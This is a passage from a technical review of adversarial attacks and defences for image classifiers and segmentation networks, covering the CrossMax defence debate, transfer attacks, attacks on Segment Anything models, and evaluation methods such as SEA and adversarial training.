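Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with a plain average, on a CIFAR-100 model with some training on perturbed images. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, and they took the absence of a complete collapse as evidence against masking. But both versions kept the random noise, which can also mask gradients. The version with the average also kept both subtractions, and the second one leaves the misleading term $a_{(1),c}$ in place.

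### The argument from recognisable images

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also use the appearance of successful attacks as evidence. Perturbations against ordinary classifiers resemble noise, but large perturbations against their model changed images in ways that made sense to a person. An attack from "pear" to "apple" drew an edge that divided the pear into two apples. Another turned a white cloud into snow on a mountain. When they started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, they got a recognisable picture of that class.

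They propose that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful will also be robust. This has some support, because models trained on perturbed images often have meaningful gradients too. Recognisable attacks also suggest that the gradient contains useful information, which seems to count against gradient masking.

However, these attacks could change pixels by up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget in the robustness tests. Following a gradient for hundreds of large steps can produce a picture of an apple even if the gradient is a poor guide to the small change that would fool the classifier. The paper's own multi-resolution attacks produced recognisable images even from ordinary classifiers and CLIP, so a recognisable image can come from the way the attack is set up. The new defence builds the same ingredients (several resolutions, noise and random shifts) into the model.

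### Two tests of the original evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, tested the defence with its published code. They first plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one leading to an adversarial example and a random one at a right angle to it. The resulting surface was full of spikes, but for an attack to work well, it should slope fairly smoothly towards higher loss.

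Most of the spikes came from the randomness. Every evaluation draws new noise, so two almost identical images can have very different losses. When Zhang and colleagues kept the random draw fixed, the loss surface became much smoother, although it still had a local minimum that could trap an attack. Averaging the loss over many draws also revealed the overall slope but left small spikes.

Their second test checked whether the original attack could find an adversarial example known to exist. They replaced the classifier's last layer and trained the new one so that every test image had a nearby image with a different label. An adequate attack should find such an image almost every time. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

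### Attacking a copy that averages

The main step in Zhang and colleagues' attack was to compute perturbations on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' predictions instead of combining them with CrossMax. On the original model, these perturbations worked better than ones computed on it directly. They should have failed if CrossMax were the true source of the robustness.

The table gives the accuracy remaining on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255. The third, fourth and fifth rows each add one change to the attack in the row above.

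| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With expectation over transformation | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps | 11.3% | – |
| Best combination of attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The models had accuracies of 88.9% and 64.1% on clean images. Even the plain 500-step attack lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, probably because many small steps average out some of the noise. Expectation over transformation lowered it by another few points. Taking more steps then cut the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half.

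None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues credit Schlarmann, Croce and Hein with describing a similar attack in a public comment at about the same time. Croce and Hein had already developed AutoAttack, and in the comment's title the three describe the original robustness evaluation as apparently invalid.

An accuracy of 10.9% is about what guessing among ten classes would give. On CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%, the defence kept some resistance to this attack. With 100 images, though, both measured accuracies have a standard error of about three points. Zhang and colleagues also could not test the strongest models. The code for the larger ensembles was not public, so they could only train a single network that combines its layers. The comparison should therefore start from their 61.8%, not the 72% in the original paper. The larger ensembles rely on the same noise and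 the same rule, so there is little reason to expect them to be immune.

### The bug in the first version and Fort's reply

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reported an even larger drop, to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures were wrong because the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

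The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code kept every pixel within 8 of its value at the start of that round. Each later round started from the previous round's perturbed image, so the total change from the clean image could reach $8n$ after $n$ rounds, or 160 out of 255 after 20. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8 after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. Clipping against the clean image in every round keeps the total change within 8.

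Fort found the error in December 2024. Jie Zhang confirmed it by email the same day, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly. The corrected version, from 2025, has the final figures of 10.9% and 13.6%. The CIFAR-10 results through 27.5% are the same in both versions because the bug was in a later stage of the attack. The CIFAR-100 results between AutoAttack and the last row come from the same early stages of the first version. Even without the later stage, the attack had removed more than half of the accuracy measured by AutoAttack on both datasets.

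In his reply, Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a demonstration model. He attacked a stronger model that combines all 54 layers in his set-up, using the perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He calls this figure preliminary and does not describe the attack in detail or say how many images he used. The figure is also only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack, because a better attack could lower it.

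Fort correctly objected that the evidence for a claim of almost no robustness was faulty. After the correction, the two sides are much closer. Both find that a suitable attack reduces accuracy on CIFAR-100 far below the original 48%, to 13.6% on one model and above 20% on another. Both figures are also well below the 42.7% that the best earlier model kept under AutoAttack.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. He showed a lecture audience two perturbed images and a short list of classes to choose from. Like the model, most people classified the house as a road and the sea as a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably correct.

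This is a fair objection to the assumption that a change of 8/255 never affects what a person sees, especially in images of only 32 by 32 pixels. But two selected images cannot show how often this happens. To explain the fall from 47.9% to 13.6%, the attack would have to change how people classify roughly a third of all the test images. Any such effect would also lower the scores of other models on the benchmark, so it would alter the comparison only if it were much more common with this defence than with the others.

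### Later work on the defence

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a master's thesis, reproduced the defence and evaluated it on CIFAR-10. It compared models with and without three additions to training: noise, shuffled resolutions and a small amount of training on perturbed images. PGD attacks on the final or intermediate layers could bring accuracy close to zero without these additions, but reduced it much less with them.

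Jabary concludes that the architecture is promising but is less robust than leading models unless training includes perturbed images. In these experiments, attacks on the whole ensemble were generally ineffective, even where attacks on individual layers did serious damage. One would expect this if CrossMax hides the gradient, but Jabary did not test that explanation by attacking a copy of the ensemble that uses averaging instead of CrossMax.

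Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and there appears to be no published version for segmentation. Adapting it would take some care. A 3-pixel shift leaves the label of a whole picture unchanged but moves the boundary between road and pavement, so the network would have to shift its label maps back before combining them. A 4 by 4 pixel copy would also contain almost nothing of a street scene.

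### CrossMax in place of maximum fusion

CrossMax itself would be easy to add to a segmentation network, because the network could use it to combine the scores from its scale branches at every pixel, instead of taking their maximum as DeepLab v2 does.

In the earlier example, the branches at 50%, 75% and 100% score the pixel 4, 5 and 6 for "road" and 7, 3 and 2 for "person". The first step of CrossMax changes these scores to −3, 0 and 0 for "road" and 0, −2 and −4 for "person". The second step changes nothing. The median is 0 for "road" and −2 for "person", so CrossMax labels the pixel "road", whereas maximum fusion labels it "person".

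CrossMax corrects the error when an attack has caused the 50% branch to misclassify a pixel, but it introduces one when that branch is the only one to correctly recognise a person there. Networks process several scales because an object may be easier to recognise at one scale than at the others, so a rule that discards the prediction that disagrees with the others could reduce accuracy on clean images.

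Taking the median over scales would help most against an attack on a single scale. In Gu and colleagues' experiment on PSPNet, a long attack at a fixed size ruined the combined prediction, although the network still worked fairly well at 50% and 75% scale. If the full-size branch outweighed the others only because it was more confident, a median over the three scales would probably have prevented much of the damage.

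A multiscale attack leaves CrossMax with few correct predictions to combine. Arnab and colleagues' joint perturbation seriously damaged every branch of DeepLab v2. At most pixels, at least two of the three branches were probably wrong, and no way of combining their scores can reliably recover the right label in that case. The attacker would not need a gradient through CrossMax, because they could bypass the fusion rule by summing a separate loss for each branch, as in the basic multiscale attack.

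## Attacking an unknown segmentation network with varied scales

An attacker who does not know the target's weights or the sizes it uses must compute the perturbation on another network, the *source*, and hope that it transfers. In early experiments by Arnab and colleagues, perturbations transferred poorly to other architectures, which kept about three-quarters or more of their clean IoU even when the perturbations covered three scales.

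He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, found similar problems on newer networks. They attacked a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone for ten steps at a budget of 8, then tested the perturbations on two other networks. The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC, where the clean scores are about 75, 78 and 65:

| Attack | Source: DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101) | FCN (VGG-16) |
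|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.4 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| SegPGD | 11.3 | 56.6 | 60.3 |
| DAG | 12.7 | 62.7 | 59.8 |

SegPGD and DAG were designed for segmentation, but they transfer worse than plain PGD. Both concentrate on pixels that the source network still labels correctly. Pixels that have already changed label may therefore stay close to the source network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is unlikely to be in the same place.

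### Overfitting to the source network

Gu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to overfitting. A perturbation is weak on every network if it is optimised for too few steps, but after too many it fits peculiarities of the source network and becomes less effective on others. On image classifiers, they found that perturbations transferred poorly after two steps, improved with more, and worsened again by about 100 steps. The decline was steepest on ResNets, which they blame on skip connections.

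Segmentation networks differ widely in how soon perturbations overfit to them. Perturbations made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone started to overfit after about five steps, while those made on FCN8s with a VGG-16 backbone showed no overfitting even after 10,000. The number of weights does not explain this, because the VGG network is much larger. He et al. count 134.5 million parameters in their FCN and 23.5 million in their DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50.

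Gu and colleagues suggest that overfitting is so fast on PSPNet because averaging over all pixels gives a very accurate gradient for the source network. But the attack on FCN8s also averages over pixels, so averaging can explain the fast overfitting only in combination with the backbone.

Even without overfitting, transfer is incomplete. After 1,000 steps on FCN8s, the perturbation lowers DeepLabv3's mIoU from 78.17 on clean images to 31.95. Gu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in how networks recognise large and small objects. DeepLabv3 uses *dilated convolutions*, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area with the same number of weights, while PSPNet pools its internal map over regions of several sizes. A perturbation fitted to one network's mixture of sizes may therefore work less well on another network.

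### Dynamic scaling

Their remedy, *dynamic scaling*, changes the image size at every step of the attack:

1. Draw a scaling factor at random between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. Resize the current attacked image and its label map by that factor.
3. Run the source network on the resized image and average the cross-entropy over its pixels.
4. Carry the gradient back through the resizing to the full-size image.
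5. Move each pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip the total change to 0.03, on a range of 0 to 1.
6. Repeat with a new factor, for 1,000 steps in all.

The label map has to be resized with the image so that each label stays with its part of the image. Since each step is a third of the perturbation budget, a pixel can reach its limit in three steps. Most of the 1,000 steps therefore change the perturbation's pattern rather than increase its strength. The procedure is expectation over transformation, with one random size per step.

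The next table compares dynamic scaling with the same attack at a fixed size. The figures are the target's mIoU, so lower values mean better transfer:

| Source | Target | VOC: clean | VOC: fixed | VOC: dynamic | Cityscapes: clean | Cityscapes: fixed | Cityscapes: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8s (VGG-16) | PSPNet (ResNet-50) | 78.55 | 29.79 | 12.21 | 64.9 | 17.95 | 3.72 |
| FCN8s (VGG-16) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 31.95 | 9.69 | 63.5 | 21.83 | 3.83 |
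| FCN8s (VGG-16) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-101) | 80.55 | 41.19 | 23.70 | 62.8 | 22.60 | 7.75 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | FCN8s (VGG-16) | 69.10 | 44.17 | 19.95 | 59.3 | 24.10 | 10.49 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | PSPNet (ResNet-101) | 79.11 | 37.06 | 16.10 | 63.01 | 24.18 | 8.04 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 6.57 | 2.56 | 63.5 | 5.05 | 1.36 |
| DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | FCN8s (VGG-16) | 69.10 | 26.19 | 19.63 | 59.3 | 21.78 | 10.61 |
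| DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | PSPNet (ResNet-101) | 79.11 | 22.01 | 12.32 | 63.01 | 21.72 | 7.97 |

Dynamic scaling improves transfer in every row, and on Cityscapes it usually cuts the remaining mIoU by more than half. The setup favours the fixed-size attack, which stops where it transfers best, after 1,000 steps on FCN8s and after five on the ResNet-based sources. A real attacker would need access to the target to choose the stopping point this way. The choice matters less with dynamic scaling, which Gu and colleagues found did not overfit even on ResNet-based sources. Transfer was already good after 200 steps and still improving at 10,000.

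They also varied the range of sizes, using PSPNet as the source and FCN8s as the target. A range of 90% to 110% already gave much better transfer than a fixed size. Widening it to 50% to 150% helped further, and going beyond that made little difference.

The gains nearly disappear when the target has been trained on perturbed images. With PSPNet as the source, dynamic scaling lowers the mIoU of a DeepLabv3 trained this way from 59.48 to 57.58. Its mIoU on clean images is 71.42.

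### Matching the target's scales or smoothing the gradient

The transfer results fit the explanation based on object sizes only partly. PSPNet and DeepLabv3 handle scale differently, but when both have a ResNet-50 backbone, a fixed-size perturbation made on PSPNet leaves DeepLabv3 with an mIoU of only 6.57. When both networks are PSPNets and only the backbone differs, the target keeps 37.06. The backbone therefore seems to be the larger obstacle, at least in this experiment. (The two ResNet-50 networks may also have started from the same pre-trained weights, which would make transfer between them easier.)

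Random resizing may work mainly the way augmentation does in training, by keeping the perturbation from relying on details of how one network responds to one image size. This would explain why size changes of only 10% help so much, even though they barely alter which objects look large or small.

Experiments on image classifiers support this reading. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, studied Input Diversity, a common addition to transfer attacks that randomly shrinks the image a little and pads it back to its original size. They used a budget of 16 on ImageNet and tested the perturbations on four other classifiers. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, Input Diversity raised the attack's average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With a ResNet-50 trained on perturbed images, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%.

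The targets were the same in both cases, so if resizing helped by preparing the perturbation for how the targets handle scale, it should have helped with both sources. Jiang and Chen propose that ordinary networks have noisy gradients, which averaging over sizes smooths out. Networks trained on perturbed images already have smoother gradients, so resizing changes the direction of the gradients without removing much noise. They present this only as a possible mechanism.

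Even a little of this training is enough to reverse the effect of Input Diversity. In a test on one target, Input Diversity raised the success rate by 13.0 points when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it by 5.5 points when the source had trained on perturbations of at most 0.5/255. The largest drop, 12.5 points, came when the source had trained on perturbations of at most 2/255.

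There appears to be no equivalent test for segmentation. Until there is one, anyone attacking with a source that was trained on perturbed images should try the attack both with and without dynamic scaling. This includes anyone evaluating a defence, because a weakened attack would make the defence look better than it is.

### Random sizes compared with a fixed set

An attacker could instead average the gradients for a fixed set of sizes at every step. Dynamic scaling needs only one gradient per step, for an image that has on average about 1.08 times as many pixels as the original. A fixed set of 50%, 75% and 100% involves processing 1.81 times as many pixels as the original at each step, so about 600 steps with the fixed set take as much computation as 1,000 dynamic steps.

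The fixed set gives a steadier gradient, which is useful when the attack has few steps or the target's sizes are known. Random sizes cover the whole range, so the perturbation cannot depend on the source network's behaviour at three particular resolutions. There appears to be no published comparison of the two with equal computation, so it is unclear which works better against an unknown segmentation network.

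The best evidence for a fixed set comes from classification. The Segmented Gaussian Pyramid of Guo and colleagues averages gradients over the original image and six smoothed, reduced copies, all enlarged back to the original size. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16, with ten steps. The seven targets were classifiers with defences, including random resizing and padding. The table shows the attack success rates:

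| Attack | Inception-v3 as source: all defences | Inception-v3 as source: random resizing | Inception-ResNet-v2 as source: all defences | Inception-ResNet-v2 as source: random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input Diversity | 13.0% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| Five brightness levels | 22.9% | 16.4% | 43.0% | 35.8% |
| Segmented Gaussian Pyramid | 32.8% | 25.3% | 54.8% | 50.1% |

The comparison with Input Diversity is uneven because the pyramid uses seven gradients per step and Input Diversity uses one. The attack that averages over copies at five brightness levels uses nearly as many gradients as the pyramid but does about ten points worse. Across four source networks, the pyramid's average lead over the best competing attack ranges from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

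The two ways of varying size can also be combined. Adding Input Diversity to the pyramid raises the success rate against random resizing from 25.3% to 38.2% with Inception-v3 as the source. The strongest combination on that source adds the pyramid to an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. It succeeds against the seven defences 74.1% of the time on average. Extending the pyramid beyond three levels helped little, perhaps because the smallest copies contain too little detail to give a useful gradient.

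### Momentum, repeated features and context

Other researchers have improved transfer between segmentation networks without relying on size. Of the single techniques tested by He and colleagues, the best was Nesterov momentum, which computes each gradient slightly ahead in the direction of the earlier ones. When attacks made on DeepLabv3 were transferred to DeepLabv3+, it lowered mIoU to 26.1, compared with 29.3 for Input Diversity and 42.3 for plain PGD. Combining momentum with random resizing and a blurred gradient lowered mIoU further, to 20.1.

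Their test may underrate random resizing. As printed, their formula resizes and pads the image but leaves the labels unchanged, so the labels would no longer line up with the objects. Gu and colleagues avoid this by resizing the labels too.

*FSPGD* attributes poor transfer to the source network's internal features. A segmentation network represents separate cars in a scene with very similar features, so an attack tends to repeat the same perturbation on each car. This repetition makes the perturbation less varied and, by this explanation, less likely to work on another network. The attack first makes the features of similar objects differ from one another, then gradually shifts to moving all features away from their clean values. It transferred better than SegPGD and other output-based attacks on both convolutional networks and transformers.

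Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, blame context. A network can use the rider to recognise a motorcycle, so it may still label the motorcycle correctly when a perturbation disturbs that part of the image. Their attack, SegTrans, removes most of the context while it computes the perturbation:

1. Divide the image into 16 cells.
2. Keep one randomly placed square of 32 by 32 pixels in each cell and turn everything else black.
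3. Make five such copies with different squares.
4. Compute the gradient for each copy and update one shared perturbation.

With $m_j$ for the mask that produces copy $j$, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L\big(f((x+r)\odot m_j),\, y\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by 0 or 1. In an image of 500 by 500 pixels, each copy keeps only about 6.6% of the pixels. The attack takes ten iterations by default, and more copies or iterations add little.

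As evidence for their explanation, Song and colleagues show that attacks succeed much more often on images with the background removed. However, such images are unlike anything in the training data, which could itself make the network easier to fool. Context can also help an attacker. Nakka and Salzmann found that networks that use more context are more vulnerable to perturbations confined to one part of the image.

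SegTrans lowers the mIoU of a DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone from 75.6 to 13.0 on Pascal VOC when the source is an FCN with ResNet-50. Song and colleagues also compared it with dynamic scaling and with EBAD, an attack that uses several source networks. The table averages the drop in mIoU over nine of their twelve settings. It leaves out the three with DeepLabv3+ on Pascal VOC, where dynamic scaling has the same figures as another attack, probably through a copying error.

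The last column estimates the typical size of each perturbation on the 0 to 255 range. It is calculated from the reported peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality, as $\mathrm{RMS} = 255 \times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$.

| Attack | Average drop in mIoU | Root-mean-square change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 27.2 | 3.3 |
| Dynamic scaling | 36.0 | 3.2 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 39.0 | 6.3 |
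| EBAD | 41.6 | 3.3 |
| SegTrans | 48.5 | 7.6 |

All the attacks had a perturbation limit of 8, but SegTrans used almost all of it while dynamic scaling used less than half. So SegTrans's advantage could come partly from its larger perturbation rather than from removing context. Dynamic scaling improves on PGD by almost nine points with a perturbation about the same size as PGD's.

Dynamic scaling probably also ran for too few steps. Song and colleagues kept the attack parameters the same for all methods, which suggests that it ran for ten iterations, while Gu and colleagues used 1,000. With 1,000 iterations, a perturbation made on PSPNet with ResNet-50 reduced DeepLabv3 with ResNet-101 to 18.57. With the same kind of source network, SegTrans reduces DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 to about 17.5. The networks and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think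 that SegTrans would beat a full-length dynamic scaling attack by much.

### Segment Anything and other promptable models

Promptable models segment whatever a user indicates. The original Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns a mask for an object marked by a point or box. SAM3, from 2025, can also find every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow bus". No attack published on these models in 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the input size.

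One likely reason is that the attacker has little uncertainty about the size. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, resize every image to 1008 by 1008 pixels before attacking SAM3. The attacker is more likely to be uncertain about the prompt. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) therefore computes perturbations for many random point prompts and tests them on 64 others. Using more points in the attack improved transfer to unseen points, much as using more sizes improves transfer to other resolutions.

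An older experiment by He et al. does include random resizing. They attacked the smallest version of SAM with a budget of 12 and applied the perturbation to two larger versions, where it remained effective. But their combined attack, which includes the resizing, transferred less well than momentum alone. They suspect that the combination suits convolutional networks better than transformers. The experiment was preliminary and they show example images instead of scores, so it is weak evidence against varying the size.

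Transfer between models related to SAM also depends on how similar they are. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) tested perturbations on several variants, including the smaller MobileSAM and EfficientSAM. At a budget of 8, mIoU fell particularly sharply for a version of HQ-SAM, probably because its architecture is close to the original SAM's.

SAM3 differs more, and some older attacks barely affect it. Wang and colleagues adapted six of them to each produce a single perturbation for all images and prompts, with a budget of 8. They measured average precision (AP), which is higher when a model finds the right objects and outlines them accurately. DarkSAM, an attack on the original SAM, left SAM3's AP at 59.5, compared with 59.4 on clean images. The region-level attack left it at 58.5. Two of the six, CPA and GRAT, did much more damage, lowering AP to 47.5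 and 21.8 respectively.

SAM3 multiplies the score of each candidate mask by its estimate of the probability that the requested object is present at all:

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the raw score of candidate $i$, $p$ is the raw score for presence, and $\sigma$ converts each to a value between 0 and 1. The new attack lowers this product, shrinks and displaces the remaining masks, and disturbs the image features shared by all prompts. It reduces average AP to 18.7. GRAT comes close to this, so much of the damage does not require an attack designed for SAM3.

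Using more varied prompts to compute the perturbation makes the attack much stronger. When Wang and colleagues used one phrase per training image, SAM3 kept an AP of 46.0, compared with 18.7 for up to four phrases. Even four phrases assigned to the wrong images reduced AP to 27.7.

The same perturbation, computed without SAM3.1's gradients, lowered the AP of this later version from 45.8 to 13.7. The two models are closely related and the test kept the image size fixed, so it provides no evidence about transfer across scales. The model on a public service would probably resize an uploaded photograph before segmenting it. An attacker who knows the final size can include that one resizing step in the gradient and does not need to average over many sizes.

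## Testing a rescaling defence and what protects better

Several rescaling defences looked strong only because the first attacks on them were weak. Those attacks failed for identifiable reasons, which anyone testing a new defence can check for.

### A test procedure

The tester needs the whole system, including the code that resizes the image and combines the results, and should do the following:

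1. Include the resizing in the gradient, with exactly the method the system uses. Otherwise the test only covers attackers who do not know about the defence.
2. Attack every scale the defence may use, and score the perturbation at each scale as well as on the fused output. This catches perturbations that ruin one scale branch while the others still supply the right labels.
3. If the size is random, draw new sizes at every step. Keep raising the number of samples and steps until the score stops falling, and measure it on fresh draws. This catches noisy gradients and perturbations that only work at the sizes used to compute them.
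4. Replace any fusion rule that blocks gradients with an average or a separate loss for each branch, then test the perturbation on the original system. This catches rules that mislead the attack, as CrossMax did.
5. Run several losses designed for segmentation and keep the strongest result for each image. This catches attacks that waste their effort on pixels that are already wrong.
6. Add perturbations computed on other networks. If they do more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is not working properly.
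7. Compare the final image with the clean original and confirm that no value differs by more than epsilon. This catches errors such as the budget bug in the first attack on CrossMax.

Raising the perturbation budget also checks whether an attack's gradients are useful. If they are, a large enough budget should bring IoU close to zero. The untargeted iterative attack on the three-scale DeepLab v2 fails this check, because raising its budget from 8 to 32 lowered IoU by only seven points.

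A transfer attack can do more damage than an attack on a network's own gradients, even when the network was trained on perturbed images. Gu and colleagues trained a DeepLabv3 this way, and 100 steps of PGD on its own gradients reduced its mIoU on Pascal VOC to 18.24. The same attack computed on a PSPNet reduced it to 16.94, and SegPGD on that PSPNet reduced it to 13.43. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, later trained a DeepLabv3 by the same method and reduced its mIoU to 0.01 with a stronger set of attacks.

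### Why plain iterative attacks overstate robustness

Let $p_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the right class at a pixel. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score is $p_y - 1$. This is −0.1 for a pixel that the network labels correctly with 90% confidence, and −0.99 for a fooled pixel where the right class has a probability of 1%. The fooled pixel therefore has almost ten times as much influence on the shared perturbation, although making its prediction worse achieves nothing.

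The attack still works, but it needs more steps. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet that Gu and colleagues trained on perturbed images had an mIoU of 28.79 after ten steps of PGD, 17.3 after 20, 9.29 after 40 and 3.95 after 100. Stopping the test at ten steps would therefore have given an mIoU about seven times as high as running it for 100.

SegPGD reduces the problem by giving misclassified pixels less weight at the start of the attack. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced this schedule with a weight that depends on the prediction itself. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which is

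$$\frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_c p_c^2}}.$$

The weight is close to 1 where the network is confidently right and close to 0 where it is confidently wrong. It changes smoothly, whereas a SegPGD weight jumps when a pixel changes label.

Croce, Singh and Hein, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, built a set of three attacks called SEA (Segmentation Ensemble Attack). Each attack uses a different loss:

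- *Masked cross-entropy* ignores misclassified pixels completely, at the risk that some of them return to their correct labels.
- *Balanced masked cross-entropy* also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. Rare classes then count as much as common ones, as they do in mIoU.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is a bounded measure of the distance between the prediction and the correct label. Its gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero.

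The next table shows how strongly a pixel influences the perturbation, relative to a pixel where the correct class has a probability of 90%. The figures follow from the formulas for a two-class network, treating the weights in CosPGD and SegPGD as fixed during each step.

| Loss | Right class at 90% | 60% | 10% (fooled) | 1% (fooled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9.9 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
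| SegPGD, halfway | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

### How much the new attacks improve on PGD

A PSPNet trained on perturbed images from Pascal VOC had an mIoU of 13.89 after 100 steps of PGD and 9.67 after 100 steps of SegPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues measured an mIoU of 6.79 for an ordinary DeepLabv3 after 100 steps of PGD, 2.69 after SegPGD and almost zero after CosPGD.

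SEA made the largest difference on networks that actually resist perturbations. At a budget of 12/255, it lowered the pixel accuracy of one such network to 28.1%, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD and 56.6% for CosPGD. It lowered the mIoU to 5.5, compared with 15.8 and 26.4 respectively.

However, SEA's advantage does not come from the losses alone. It runs 300 steps for each of its three losses, while the other attacks ran 300 in total. It also adjusts the step size automatically and starts with twice the allowed budget, then reduces it to one and a half times and finally to the real limit. Matyasko and colleagues later gave every loss this same optimiser and 300 steps. These are the pixel accuracies they measured on the same network, next to the earlier figures:

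| Loss | Croce, Singh and Hein | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 53.1% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7% |

With the shared optimiser, CosPGD improves by 22 points and overtakes both SegPGD and Jensen-Shannon, so much of its apparent weakness came from its previous optimiser. Plain cross-entropy remains far behind, so the choice of loss matters too.

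Matyasko and colleagues propose TsallisPGD, which multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$ and raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. At first, pixels with $p_y$ around 75% have the most influence, and by the end the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. TsallisPGD had the best average rank across 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, although its lead over masked cross-entropy was often below one point.

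### No single attack finds every weakness

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks with a budget of 8/255 on 22 networks trained on perturbed images, and kept the strongest result for each image. The attacks included DAG, an early version of SEA with four losses, and two of their own based on the Adam optimiser. The next table shows some results for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes. The figures are mIoU averaged image by image, and the column headings describe the images used in training.

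| Attack | Clean only | Half perturbed (DDC-AT) | All perturbed with PGD | All perturbed with SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| DAG, smaller step size | 5.5 | 45.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| Adam, cosine loss | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Adam, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Strongest of ten for each image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 |

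The full set of attacks reduces the DDC-AT network's score to zero, although DAG alone barely lowers it. The best single attack also varies by network. In the last column, plain cross-entropy with Adam beats Jensen-Shannon, so the newer losses cannot simply replace the older one.

The choice of metric can also hide damage. Suppose one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another contains a bird of 100, and an attack removes only the small bird from the predicted segmentation. When pixels are pooled across the two images, the share of bird pixels labelled correctly and the IoU for "bird" are both still about 99%. Averaging the two images' separate IoU scores gives 50%.

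Halmosi and colleagues found that, under attack, the smaller of two robust networks from Croce and colleagues preserved large objects but lost many small ones. Leaving out the background, its pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC fell from 86.4% to 53.0%, while its image-by-image mIoU fell from 42.3 to 7.3. A test of a rescaling defence should report both metrics, particularly because shrinking an image already removes detail from small objects.

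### Adversarial training

Training on perturbed images, or *adversarial training*, is the defence best supported by evidence. In each training step, an attack perturbs the current images and the network learns to label them correctly. With $k$ attack steps, this takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

Croce and colleagues reduced the training compute by starting from an image classifier that already resisted perturbations. They tested this on UPerNet, a segmentation network with a modern convolutional backbone, and scored it with SEA. The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC, where the same network scores 77.2 after ordinary training. Training compute is relative to 50 epochs of ordinary training and excludes the starting classifier.

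| Attack steps, epochs, starting classifier | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 50 epochs, ordinary | 3 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 steps, 50 epochs, robust | 3 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| 2 steps, 300 epochs, ordinary | 18 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
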